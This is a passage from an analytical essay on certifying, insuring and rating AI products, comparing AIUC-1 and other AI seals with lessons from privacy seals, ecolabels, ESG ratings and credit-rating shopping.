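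Zeltser relays Zack Korman's argument that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders reply that they will lose money if they certify a dangerous agent and it causes a claim. This is a good reply in principle, but its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears.

Suppose, with invented figures, that AIUC earns $30,000 by certifying an agent and that the insurance policy would pay $5 million for a serious data leak. The agent has a fault that a careful test would require the seller to fix. If a careless test misses it, the chance of a leak rises from 1% to 2% a year, which adds $50,000 a year to expected claims. If AIUC bore the whole loss, these extra claims would exceed its fee, and it would have good reason not to pass the agent. If AIUC bore a tenth of the loss and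 other insurers bore the rest, its share of the extra claims would be only $5,000 a year, and it would again have a financial incentive to pass the agent.

AIUC can't bear the whole loss. Coverager reports that AIUC's policies cover losses of up to $50 million, more than three times what the company had raised. Established insurers back them. In February 2026 AIUC arranged what TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) calls the first policy for an AI agent. It covers ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, for data leaks and for financial losses when an agent makes things up. Traditional insurers also back this policy. Armilla, the Canadian start-up that also assesses and insures AI, has a similar structure. Lloyd's' *Armilla AI* describes it as a managing general agent, a firm that writes policies on behalf of insurers who pay most or all of the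 claims.

A certifier in this position can lose its backers, and with them its insurance business, if claims mount up, but that penalty comes late. The partner insurers may be the better check, since they have their own money at stake and can demand AIUC's test results before agreeing to cover an agent. They would need to know which results predict losses, though, and nobody has much data. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies the lack of data on how often AI causes losses, and how large they are, as the problem that delays all other progress. Proposals to replace auditors with compulsory insurance face the same problem. Trout, who has since joined AIUC, reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their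 ordinary policies. Exclusions create customers for AIUC, but they also suggest that experienced underwriters don't yet trust anyone's tests enough to set a price.

For now, the insurance is probably worth more than a promise to guard one's reputation and less than the founders' argument implies. If the insurers published a few years of claims on certified and uncertified agents, the data would settle the question fairly well.

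### The accountants join in

On 19 October 2026, AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the much older professional body for certified public accountants in the United States. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two are offering a joint review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The review combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The offering is still a pilot. The full launch is expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

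SOC 2 arose because companies that hand their payroll or customer records to a software supplier want to know that the supplier looks after them, but a supplier with thousands of customers can't let each of them inspect its offices. Instead, the supplier hires an independent, licensed accountant, who examines its controls and writes a report that all the customers can read. The AICPA's criteria cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether the system processes data correctly. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also checks whether the controls worked over a period, typically several months.

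Control Institute's *Attestation Standards* explains that in a SOC 2 report an accountant gives a professional opinion on particular controls over a particular period, and doesn't guarantee that the company has no security problems. The report isn't a certificate, although sellers often talk as if it were. Zeltser adds that SOC 2 leaves out the risks specific to agents. For the hiring agent, an employer could learn from a SOC 2 report that only authorised staff at the seller can open applicants' files, and from AIUC's tests whether a stranger can trick the agent into revealing them.

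An examination that covers a period suits AI rather well. Suppose the seller has a rule that nobody may change the agent's underlying model without repeating the bias tests. An accountant could pick ten changes from the past six months and look for the test results. The accountant would catch a seller that skipped the tests, but wouldn't learn whether the tests were any good.

The accountants also bring authority that AIUC lacks. American states license them, and an accountant who signs a false report can lose the license. The profession has had rules on independence for decades. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA told the Journal of Accountancy that accountants are "really well positioned" to provide trust in AI because of their credibility and skills. Her point about credibility is easier to accept than her point about skills when it comes to how models behave, where the accountants depend on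 AIUC.

A license also does not remove the pressure to please clients. Zeltser writes that some SOC 2 auditors compete for repeat business by promising a fast and easy examination, and that this has threatened the credibility of SOC reports. The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that it opened a public consultation in October and that comments close in mid-January. The joint offering will therefore reach the market around the time the rules for half of it may change.

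Judging by their press releases, sellers are enthusiastic about AIUC-1. In May 2026 Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced that it was the first AI platform in audit and advisory to earn the certificate. KPMG was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to earn it. Bramwell (2026) reports in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* that in November BlackLine became the first "agentic financial operations platform" to do so. These categories are so narrow that many other companies could also claim to be first, and a buyer can't tell from such claims how many applicants AIUC has turned down.

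### Seals from other trades

Some organisations that already certified other things now certify the use of AI too. The Alliance for Audited Media has checked the circulation figures of American newspapers and magazines since 1914. Publishers used to exaggerate their sales, which determined what advertisers paid, so advertisers helped to found the organisation and still sit on its board. In 2025 it introduced an Ethical AI certification, which examines publishers' policies and practices, such as whether editors check AI-assisted articles and whether readers are told about them. The Alliance's authority comes from advertisers' long acceptance of its circulation counts. That authority extends only partly to AI, because deciding whether a newsroom uses AI ethically takes more judgment than counting newspapers.

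URAC, a nonprofit that reviews American health plans and pharmacies, launched its health care AI programme in the same year. The programme has two tracks, one for organisations that use AI in care and one for companies that develop it. URAC reviews how they govern and test the technology, tell people about it and watch for problems once it is in use. It calls the result an accreditation, as is usual in health care, though ISO and IEC would call it certification. Many state and federal programmes accept URAC's older reviews. A regulator that trusts URAC to judge a pharmacy hasn't necessarily agreed to trust it to judge a diagnostic model, though hospitals may well assume it has.

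TrustArc, which sells privacy services, has offered a Responsible AI certification since 2024. TrustArc assesses how a company governs its AI, and especially how it handles personal data, against criteria compiled by TrustArc from laws and published frameworks. No regulator appointed it to do this. Its authority comes from more than 25 years of putting privacy seals on websites, mostly under the name TRUSTe.

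Large accounting firms also sell their own versions. In June 2025 PwC (2025) launched Assurance for AI, a set of services that examine whether a client designs, deploys and runs its AI responsibly. PwC's authority comes from its professional license and famous name. A PwC report, a URAC accreditation and an AIUC-1 certificate involve different examinations, and only the one for AIUC-1 necessarily includes an attack on the product.

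### Scorecards that no company ordered

Campaign groups grade AI companies without being asked. The company doesn't choose or pay the assessor, and it can't keep a bad result private. But the assessor usually sees only public information and whatever the company volunteers.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of very powerful AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on eight companies under 35 headings, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models and whether it protects whistleblowers. The evidence came from published documents, other people's test results and a questionnaire, which five companies answered. A panel of outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, and Alibaba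 got the lowest, a D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people.

The institute is funded by donations, mainly from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and low grades help its case. Using outside graders reduces this conflict of interest, though the institute still chooses the graders and the categories. The grades' dependence on published evidence is harder to fix, and it means they probably measure openness more reliably than safety. A very careful company that publishes nothing will get a poor grade, while a company with a good publications team may get a better grade than it deserves.

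Common Sense Media began by telling American parents which films were suitable for children. It now also rates AI products by risk, from minimal to unacceptable. Its reviewers mostly test products by opening accounts as a child or teenager would and chatting about drugs, sex, self-harm and other difficult subjects, so they don't need companies to fill in a questionnaire. Its money comes from donors and business partnerships. In 2024 it agreed to work with OpenAI, one of its partners, on AI guidance for families, and in January 2026 the two jointly backed a California ballot measure on children and AI. Common Sense rated ChatGPT a moderate risk, better than several rivals. The rating may be fair, but a reader would want to know about the partnership.

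Google appears in both scorecards.

| | AI Safety Index | Common Sense Media |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject of the grade | The company | The versions of Gemini, Google's chatbot, for under-13s and for teenagers |
| Main evidence | Documents, others' test results and a questionnaire | Conversations with the product |
| Who decides | Outside experts | The organisation's own reviewers |
| Google's result | C, third of eight (December 2025) | High risk for both versions (September 2025) |

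Google's C and third place in the index sound passable, while Common Sense's "high risk" rating sounds alarming. The ratings differ mostly because the two groups asked different questions, and Google could do decently on one and poorly on the other. The index's experts mainly wanted to know whether Google tests its most capable models for dangerous abilities and has a plan for what to do if it finds them. Common Sense wanted to know what an upset 12-year-old might read. Its reviewers concluded that both versions were largely the adult product with extra filters, which could let through unsafe mental health advice and inappropriate material on sex and drugs.

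The evidence also differs. Google disputed parts of the Common Sense assessment and suspected that the reviewers had referred to features that under-18s can't use, but said it couldn't be sure without seeing their questions. By contrast, a company that answers the index's questionnaire knows the questions. Publishing the test conversations would let outsiders settle such disputes, but developers could then train their products to pass the tests.

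The two scorecards partly agree. Anthropic did best in the index, and Common Sense gave Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which is meant for adults, its lowest risk rating. Meta did badly in both. This agreement is some reassurance that the grades aren't arbitrary, although ratings of companies' environmental and social records disagree a great deal. Using one scorecard for the other's purpose is still a mistake. If the hiring agent's sales page shows the index, the employer can learn something about the model developer's plans for catastrophes, but almost nothing about how well the agent handles hiring.

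### What happened to privacy seals on the web

TRUSTe started in 1997 as a nonprofit, when many people were afraid to type a credit card number into a website. A site could display its seal, which included the word "trust", if it paid a fee, published a privacy policy and agreed to follow it. TRUSTe reviewed the policy and handled complaints.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, published in 2011 by the economist Benjamin Edelman, compared sites that had TRUSTe's seal with sites that didn't. He used early 2006 data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated testers visited websites, downloaded their software and gave them email addresses. A site counted as untrustworthy if, for instance, it passed on spyware or brought a flood of junk mail. Among several hundred thousand popular sites, 5.4% of those with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with about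 2.5% of those without it.

Visitors would have done better to treat the seal as a mild warning. Edelman still found a significant gap when he compared certified sites only with other complex commercial sites, so the certified sites didn't look worse merely because complex businesses have more ways to misbehave. TRUSTe could fairly object that it certified privacy policies and never promised that a site was free of spyware. Edelman also advised SiteAdvisor, so he had an interest in its measurements. But few visitors would have distinguished a site's privacy policy from its software, and under the same measure, sites with a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was stricter about whom it accepted, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

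The mechanism is *adverse selection*, in which an offer attracts the people its maker least wants. A famous, honest shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it. An unknown shop gains more, and a dishonest one may gain the most, since careful customers would otherwise stay away. If the certifier checks very little, the dishonest shop also pays no more for the seal than anyone else.

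A hypothetical example shows how far this can go. Of 100 shops, 90 are honest and 10 are not. Nine honest shops and five dishonest ones think the seal is worth its price. If the certifier accepts everyone, 5 of the 14 shops with seals are dishonest, or 36%, compared with 10% of all shops. If it checks properly and catches four of the five, one of the ten remaining shops is dishonest, so choosing a shop with the seal is still no better than picking one at random. In this example, the certifier has to catch more than four in five dishonest applicants before the seal is a good sign to customers.

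The sellers that most want an AI seal may be the ones buyers have most reason to doubt, such as a new company with an untested hiring agent. Some will be honest start-ups with no other way to prove themselves, which is a good reason for seals to exist. But a certifier will find it hard to be strict enough if it charges these sellers a fee and fears losing them to a more lenient competitor, as credit raters did with bond issuers. It would be useful to know what share of applicants a scheme rejects, because one that rejects nobody either has unusually good applicants or isn't checking much.

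In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused TRUSTe of deceiving the public. TRUSTe had told people that it re-examined every certified site each year. According to the commission, it had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It had also let clients keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled, paid $200,000 and agreed to stop misrepresenting its checks. Three years later it changed its name to TrustArc.

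The commission acted because TRUSTe had broken a specific promise. It didn't accuse TRUSTe of setting its standards too low or of certifying untrustworthy sites, and a certifier that promises very little would be hard to pursue in the same way. AIUC, however, has publicly committed to quarterly tests, and someone can check whether it runs them. If it sold certificates based on tests it didn't run, the 2014 case would give the commission a precedent.

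## Environmental labels and ESG ratings after they multiplied

A company that wants to look green can choose from hundreds of labels, whereas TRUSTe competed with a handful of other privacy seals. The largest global directory lists 457 environmental labels in 199 countries (Price 2020, *Ecolabel Index*). According to the European Commission's *Green claims*, the European Union alone has 230 sustainability labels and another 100 for green energy, and half of all green labels there have weak verification or none. (Just Food quotes the Commission's more careful wording, "almost half".) Shoppers can't tell whether an unchecked label is accurate.

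The Commission has also studied green claims in general, most of which don't involve a label. In 2020 it found that 53.3% of the claims it examined were vague, misleading or unfounded, and that 40% had no supporting evidence, according to EUbusiness.

### Labels of unknown strictness

Around 2010, 89% of televisions were eligible for America's ENERGY STAR label, but only 11% of light fixtures were. The label looked the same on both, but it meant much less on a television. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2010) models what a sensible shopper should conclude from a label like this. In the model, every label is honest, so a product carries one only if it meets the standard, but the shopper doesn't know how high the standard is.

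Suppose that product quality and the labelling standard each range from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Before seeing any label, the shopper expects a quality of 1/2. If she knew the standard, she would expect an average quality of 3/4 for a labelled product and 1/4 for an unlabelled one. When she doesn't know it, she expects 2/3 and 1/3. A label might mean that the product is good or that the standard is low, so she raises her estimate of the product's quality and lowers her estimate of the standard from 1/2 to 1/3.

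Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke that he wouldn't join a club with standards low enough to admit him. It especially hurts companies with bad reputations. If a notorious polluter displays a label, shoppers suspect the label, so a polluter that has cleaned up struggles to prove it.

More labels make this worse. Suppose each label has its own standard, which shoppers don't know, and a company displays the toughest label it can get. Shoppers can then infer from any label only that the product met the easiest standard on offer. With *n* labels, the expected quality is (*n* + 3)/(2(*n* + 2)) for a labeled product and 1/(*n* + 2) for an unlabeled one. The top row below is the earlier example, and the other rows extend it.

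| Number of labels | Products that qualify for at least one | Expected quality with a label | Expected quality without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 97% | 0.52 | 0.03 |

Forest products alone had more than 30 labels when the paper came out. With that many, a shopper learns almost nothing from seeing a label, since it raises her estimate of the product only from 0.5 to 0.52. But a product without a label now looks terrible, so companies keep paying for labels that provide almost no information. The same market could instead settle into a pattern where few companies buy labels and shoppers conclude nothing from a missing one.

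Real shoppers are probably less confused than those in the model, since they sometimes know that a campaign group's label is stricter than an industry's. Harbaugh and colleagues accept that a clear ranking would help, such as LEED's gold and silver levels for buildings. They also find that one label, not necessarily the strictest, can restore much of the lost information if shoppers come to expect it from every company that can get it, as many do with the Nordic Swan in Scandinavia. Shoppers can then infer that a company displaying a different label couldn't get the expected one.

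### When campaigners and an industry both run a label

In 1993 a coalition that included Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund started the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies well-managed forests. A year later the American Forest and Paper Association launched a more flexible rival, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. In 2005 campaigners took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* that compared the industry's scheme to a fox guarding a henhouse. Their criticism may have been too harsh, because the industry's scheme was the one that attracted the cleaner firms in Lenox and Nash's comparison of trade associations.

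Fischer and Lyon (2014), in *Competing Environmental Labels*, ask whether a second label of this kind helps the environment. They assume everyone understands both labels perfectly, which removes the confusion in the other model. In their model, shoppers pay more for cleaner products, but each further improvement adds less to the price. Improvements cost some companies more than others, and a company adopts a label if the higher price more than covers the cost of meeting the standard, so a stricter label attracts fewer companies.

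The campaigners choose the standard that maximizes total clean-up, calculated as the standard multiplied by the share of companies that adopt it. The trade association chooses the one that maximizes its industry's profit. The results below are for an example where companies' costs are evenly spread.

| | Standard | Share of companies | Total clean-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaigners' label alone | 9.0 | 15.6% | 1.40 |
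| Industry label alone | 2.2 | 43.2% | 0.94 |
| Campaigners' label, with a rival | 9.0 | 8.4% | 0.76 |
| Industry label, with a rival | 1.5 | 42.3% | 0.65 |

When both labels exist, nearly half of the campaigners' companies switch to the industry label. The industry association also relaxes its standard, because the companies that could most easily meet a high one have chosen the campaigners' label. But many companies that would have done nothing under the campaigners' label alone now do a little. The two effects cancel out exactly, so the total is 1.40 with one label or two.

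That tie depends on costs being spread evenly. In simulations with other patterns, Fischer and Lyon found that two labels did better than the campaigners' label alone when most companies found improvement expensive and a few found it cheap. A single label is then either too strict for most companies or too easy for the leaders, and a second label gives the rest a standard they can meet. Two labels are also more likely to help when costs vary widely, since each can serve different companies.

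Competition between labels did harm when companies had similar costs, or when most could improve cheaply and a few couldn't. In those cases one strict label would have covered much of the industry, and the second mainly gave companies an easier standard to meet. The outcome also depended on what shoppers would pay for. In one simulation, they paid most of their premium for the first small improvement. The campaigners relaxed their standard to compete, but their share of companies still fell from 80% to 20%. Whenever the campaigners relaxed their standard, the environment ended up worse off than with their label alone.

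The order in which the labels arrive also matters. If the industry's label comes first, adding a campaigners' label always helps, since the campaigners enter only if they can reduce the damage. Industry profits are higher with two labels than with either one alone, so an industry's support for a second label doesn't show whether it benefits anyone else. Fischer and Lyon suggest that competition may be useful in an industry's early years, when few companies know how to improve cheaply, and that the labels should perhaps merge later. They didn't test this against real labels, and they note that nobody has enough data to test it properly.

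Campaigners can also hinder each other. *Inefficient NGO labels*, a later paper, models competition between non-profits' broad labels, such as sustainability, and narrow ones, such as bird-friendliness. In the model, the wrong set of labels emerges, and an established group may narrow its own label to keep newcomers out.

### Why ESG raters disagree

Investors who want more than a pass or fail can buy ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance records. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the 2014 ratings of 924 companies by six agencies, including MSCI, Moody's and S&P Global. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99. Some companies in the top tenth on one agency's ESG scale were below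 average on another's.

Investors, rather than the rated companies, pay for these ratings, so rating shopping can't explain the gap. To find the cause, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and product safety. They then divided the disagreement into differences of *scope* (what an agency looks at), *measurement* (how it judges those things) and *weights* (how much each counts).

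An invented example shows how the three work. Two raters score the same AI company out of 100.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 80 (weight 50%) | 40 (weight 60%) |
| Security | 60 (weight 30%) | 60 (weight 20%) |
| Protection of whistleblowers | 90 (weight 20%) | Not covered |
| Safety of child users | Not covered | 30 (weight 20%) |
| Overall score | 76 | 42 |

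Suppose Rater A dropped whistleblowers and looked at child users instead. Its overall score would fall from 76 to 64, so scope accounts for 12 points of the gap. Suppose also that A judged the company's testing by counting published test reports, while B ran its own tests and found that the company had missed a good deal. If A adopted B's method, its testing score would drop from 80 to 40 and its overall score from 64 to 44, so measurement accounts for 20 points. Switching to B's weights would remove the last two points.

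The real ratings showed much the same pattern. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%. When Berg and colleagues tried another statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weights still mattered little. Adjusting the formula is therefore unlikely to reconcile the ratings. An investor who cares more about security can easily change its weight, and can leave out topics that only one rater covers. But if two raters score the same company's testing at 80 and 40, someone has to examine the testing itself to resolve the difference.

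Some of the measurement problem comes from raters' general impressions of a company. An agency that gave a company good marks in one category tended to give it good marks in the others, and this halo effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. Analysts may specialise in particular companies and come to like or dislike them. Some agencies also won't give a good mark to a company that leaves a question blank, whatever its record. The AI Safety Index could have a similar problem, since not every company answered its questionnaire.

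Berg (2025), in a later article also called *Aggregate Confusion*, favors standardizing what companies disclose but warns that regulating how raters interpret it may hinder innovation. He expects ESG ratings to keep disagreeing because there is no single outcome to check them against, whereas credit ratings can be checked against defaults. AI safety ratings fall between the two. People can count data leaks and break-ins by AI agents, so ratings of those risks could eventually be checked, but nobody can yet check a grade for a company's plans to control AI that surpasses people. For now, a common format for reporting incidents and test results would probably improve AI ratings more than a common scoring formula would.

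### The European Union's rule on labels

Since 27 September 2026, Directive 2024/825 has barred companies from showing consumers in the EU a sustainability label unless a public authority established the label or it belongs to a certification scheme that meets certain conditions. The law firm Cooley's *Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive* (2026) lists Fairtrade, B Corp and the FSC's label among the labels the rule covers.

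The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), which isn't legally binding, explains the conditions. The scheme's owner has to consult experts and other interested parties on the requirements, publish them, and admit any company that is willing and able to comply. A competent third party has to monitor compliance, and it must be independent of the companies that use the label and a separate legal entity from the scheme's owner. A company may own the scheme behind its own label, provided its competitors can join.

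Each scheme still sets its own standard, so a lax label can stay on the market if an independent party confirms that its users meet that standard. The directive deals directly with the weak verification that the Commission found, but much less with the problems in the two economic models. It doesn't limit the number of labels, and publishing the requirements helps only shoppers who read them. In Fischer and Lyon's model, a second label can do harm even though every label is perfectly reliable.

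The Commission had proposed going further. According to the EEAS's *Consumer protection*, its Green Claims Directive would have barred member states from creating new public labels and required new private labels to be approved in advance and to be more environmentally ambitious than existing ones. The Commission later backed away from the proposal. The European Greens' *People have the right to know what they’re buying* objects that this gives greenwashing companies "a blank cheque" and undercuts honest ones. (The party also applies the 53% figure to labels, though the Commission's study was about claims.) The Greens have a point about honest companies, which pay for real improvements and then compete with companies that make vague promises. But requiring every new label to be more ambitious than the old ones would also have kept out the easier second label that helps when most companies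 can't meet a strict standard.

Many member states missed the March 2026 deadline for writing the narrower directive into national law, according to ClimatePartner's *EmpCo Directive* (2026), a page from a company that sells climate certification. Before the rule took effect, Worthington's *Are businesses prepared for the EU’s ban on non-certified Sustainability Labels?* warned that many businesses and label owners hadn't begun to adapt, and that companies could face fines and injunctions.

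Goods already on the shelves are not exempt, which is hard on small sellers with printed packaging. The European Commission suggests covering old labels with stickers and says national authorities may consider whether a seller has made reasonable efforts. In France the change may be smaller than it sounds. Alice Chonik of the French consumer authority told CosmeticObs that inspectors have always treated misuse of labels, such as displaying one after a company's membership has ended, as a misleading commercial practice and will continue to do so.

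The directive covers only marketing to consumers, so it doesn't apply to a seal on the hiring agent, which its maker sells to employers. Whether it covers a seal on a consumer chatbot is less clear. The directive applies to labels about "social characteristics", which include equal treatment and ethical commitments, so a regulator could perhaps argue that an "ethical AI" badge is a sustainability label. AIUC would have difficulty meeting the rule on separate entities, because it owns the AIUC-1 standard and runs the test attacks. It would probably have to get another company to run them.

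### Whether AI needs one label or several

The best reason to let AI labels compete is that there are no settled tests, a problem Cotra raised about rules for auditors. Competing certifiers can try different tests, and insurance claims may eventually show which ones predict harm. Specialists can also do things that a general scheme can't. URAC, for example, knows hospitals and pharmacies, which a certifier of AI agents has little reason to know.

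Trellis' *How to Maximize the Performance of Ecolabels*, written in reply to criticism from Lyon, makes a related argument about environmental labels. It accepts that non-profit labels may be stricter but argues that they don't always have the greatest impact. The Ecolabel Index's *Global Ecolabel Monitor 2010* (2010) found that non-profit labels tended to use more rigorous methods, such as follow-up audits. But a strict label that 5% of companies adopt may achieve less than a moderate one that half of them adopt. Fischer and Lyon's campaigners also weigh strictness against adoption in this way.

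A strict newcomer might also shame a lax label into improving. In Fischer and Lyon's model, the industry label instead gets weaker once it has a strict rival, but they leave out campaigning and suggest it for later work. Suppose a new certifier published attacks that broke agents with a competitor's certificate. The competitor would have to respond, and could do so by making its tests tougher. This would work only if buyers heard about the failures and cared.

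Whether competition helps may depend on two of the model's conditions. AI probably meets one of them, because a few well-staffed companies can make an agent safer fairly cheaply and most start-ups can't. The other is more worrying, because if an employer's purchasing form requires only *a* certificate, the easiest one to get earns the full premium, and strict certifiers will have to relax their standards or lose customers.

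The comparison with environmental labels is weakest on how certifiers are funded. Fischer and Lyon assume that grants, donations or membership dues pay for the labels, and they deliberately leave out for-profit certifiers such as AIUC. Harbaugh and colleagues describe a 1999 result by the economist Alessandro Lizzeri, in which a certifier that only maximises profit will often choose the lowest possible standard. Almost every company can meet that standard, and each will pay a lot to avoid being the one without a certificate. AIUC has an incentive to set a higher standard because it bears a share of insurance losses.

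AI buyers have one advantage over the shopper in the lighting aisle. Harbaugh and colleagues say their model fits consumer goods best, because professional buyers have strong reasons to find out what a standard means. A security chief about to give an agent access to a million customer records can read the AIUC-1 requirements and ask for the test results. If enough security chiefs settle on the same certificate, it could become the one everybody expects, and they could then infer something about a vendor that lacks it. The job applicant, who never sees the purchasing form, would still depend on the security chiefs asking about age bias.

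## Credit ratings and shopping for the best one

For decades, bond investors have had a few well-known raters whose grades everybody expects to see, and AI buyers may be heading towards something similar. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a credit rating is an opinion on how likely the borrower is to repay it. Ratings run from AAA, the safest, down to D, for a borrower that has already defaulted, and anything from BBB− upwards counts as *investment grade*. The raters had long experience and a lot of reputation to lose, but in the financial crisis they still had to downgrade AAA securities more than 11,000 times, according to *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009).

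### How borrowers came to choose and pay their raters

John Moody published the first ratings in 1909, of railroad bonds, and sold them to investors in thick manuals. *The Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2010) describes how regulators then made the ratings compulsory. In 1936 American bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative, even if a bank had researched a bond itself and trusted it. State insurance regulators and federal pension regulators later wrote ratings into their own rules.

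By 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, worried that a bogus agency might sell AAA ratings to anyone who paid. It created an official category of recognised rating organisations and immediately admitted Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Over the next 25 years it let in only four more firms, and mergers brought the number back to three by the end of 2000.

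A borrower that wanted to sell debt to banks therefore needed a rating from one of these firms, even if no investor learned anything from it. Meanwhile, S&P told readers in its standard disclaimer that they "should not rely on any credit rating" when making an investment decision.

The agencies switched from charging investors to charging borrowers in the early 1970s, and nobody has established why. White lists several possible reasons. Investors could now photocopy the manuals, and the collapse of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 made borrowers more eager to prove they were sound. The agencies may also have belatedly noticed that regulation had given borrowers a strong reason to pay. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reports that by 2008 S&P was charging companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, with a minimum of $67,500. At the full rate,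 a $500 million bond would bring in $212,500.

The new arrangement caused little trouble for thirty years. There were thousands of borrowers, so no single one could hurt an agency by leaving. Most of them also published accounts, so outsiders could spot an absurd rating. The usual complaint was that the agencies were too harsh. In 1995 a Colorado school district sued Moody's, claiming that it had marked down the district's bonds because the district hadn't hired the agency. Those thirty years are evidence against the view that an assessment is always ruined when the assessed party pays for it.

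Neither protection existed for mortgage securities, because a few investment banks brought in a large share of the deals and outsiders couldn't easily see what the deals contained. Frontier AI looks more like this market than like the one for ordinary corporate bonds, since an evaluator has only a handful of possible clients and the public can't inspect how the models are trained.

### The arithmetic of asking again

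Suppose an AI product needs 80 points to pass a test and its true score is 70. Every rater is honest but makes independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. A rater will pass the product if they err by 10 points or more in its favor, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of *n* raters passes it is 1 − 0.84ⁿ. The table compares this product with a better one, whose true score is 85.

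| Raters asked | 70-point product: best score passes | 85-point product: best score passes | 70-point product: average passes | 85-point product: average passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 69% | 16% | 69% |
| 3 | 40% | 97% | 4% | 81% |
| 5 | 58% | over 99% | 1% | 87% |

If each seller asks one rater, the good product is more than four times as likely to pass as the weak one. If each asks five and publishes the best result, the good product is less than twice as likely to pass. A buyer then learns much less from a pass, even though no rater has lied or lowered a standard.

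The last two columns show what happens if sellers have to publish every score and buyers take the average. The raters' errors tend to cancel out, so asking more raters hurts the weak product, and its seller would do best to stop at one. Even publishing only the number of raters would help. The best of five scores is on average about 12 points too high, so a buyer who knew that the seller had tried five raters could subtract 12.

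Sellers gain less from shopping for ratings if raters tend to make the same mistakes. If half the variance in raters' errors came from a common source, the best of five scores for the weak product would average 78 instead of 82. This complicates the argument that AI certifiers should compete by trying different tests, because different tests may reveal more about a product but also give its seller more chances of a lucky result.

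### Honest raters and raters who give way

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp published a model of rating shopping in 2009 that works much this way. The raters try to be accurate, but the issuer picks the rating it likes best, so the published ratings come out too high. White compares the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who overestimated the prize by the most. Skreta and Veldkamp's main addition is that issuers gain more from shopping when a security is complicated, because raters disagree more about it than about a simple bond. An AI agent is probably closer to the complicated security.

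*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009; final version 2012) presents a model in which raters can lie. A rater assesses an investment and offers the issuer a rating, and the issuer pays only if it decides to use the rating. Some investors take ratings at face value. A rater that inflates a rating earns a fee now but risks its reputation, and with it future fees, if the investment fails. Raters are more tempted to inflate ratings in a boom, when there are more trusting investors.

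Two raters can also serve investors worse than one, even if raters stay just as honest, because the issuer can publish the favorable rating and hide the other from investors. In the earlier example, adding a second rater raises the weak product's chance of getting at least one pass from 16% to 29%.

Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay before they learn the rating, and that raters disclose every rating they produce. Both rules are necessary because issuers who pay in advance can still hide a bad rating if disclosure isn't required, and raters who must disclose can still offer a generous rating to win the work if they are paid only afterward.

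### What happened when Fitch grew

Becker and Milbourn used Fitch's growth to test whether competition improves ratings. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. They tested whether S&P's and Moody's ratings changed more where Fitch's share grew more, after allowing for differences between years and between industries.

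When Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, about one firm in five got a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. With controls for each firm's finances, the estimate fell to about one in nine and became statistically weaker. Ratings also became less informative about bond prices and defaults. Firms rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade firms where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

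Becker and Milbourn argue that this isn't good evidence for rating shopping. S&P and Moody's rate essentially every corporate bond sold to the American public, whether or not the borrower pays them, so a borrower can't make a bad rating disappear. They think competition did harm instead because an agency that expects lower profits in the future has less reason to protect its reputation today.

Researchers also dispute whether competition did any damage. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *A Reexamination of the Effect of Fitch's Market Share on Credit Ratings*, found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they controlled for hidden differences between industries. If Fitch happened to grow in industries that deserved better ratings for some unmeasured reason, Becker and Milbourn's result would be misleading. They had tried to rule this out by predicting Fitch's growth from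 its 1995 share alone, and their default results are harder to explain away. But the corporate bond evidence seems too contested to rely on heavily by itself.

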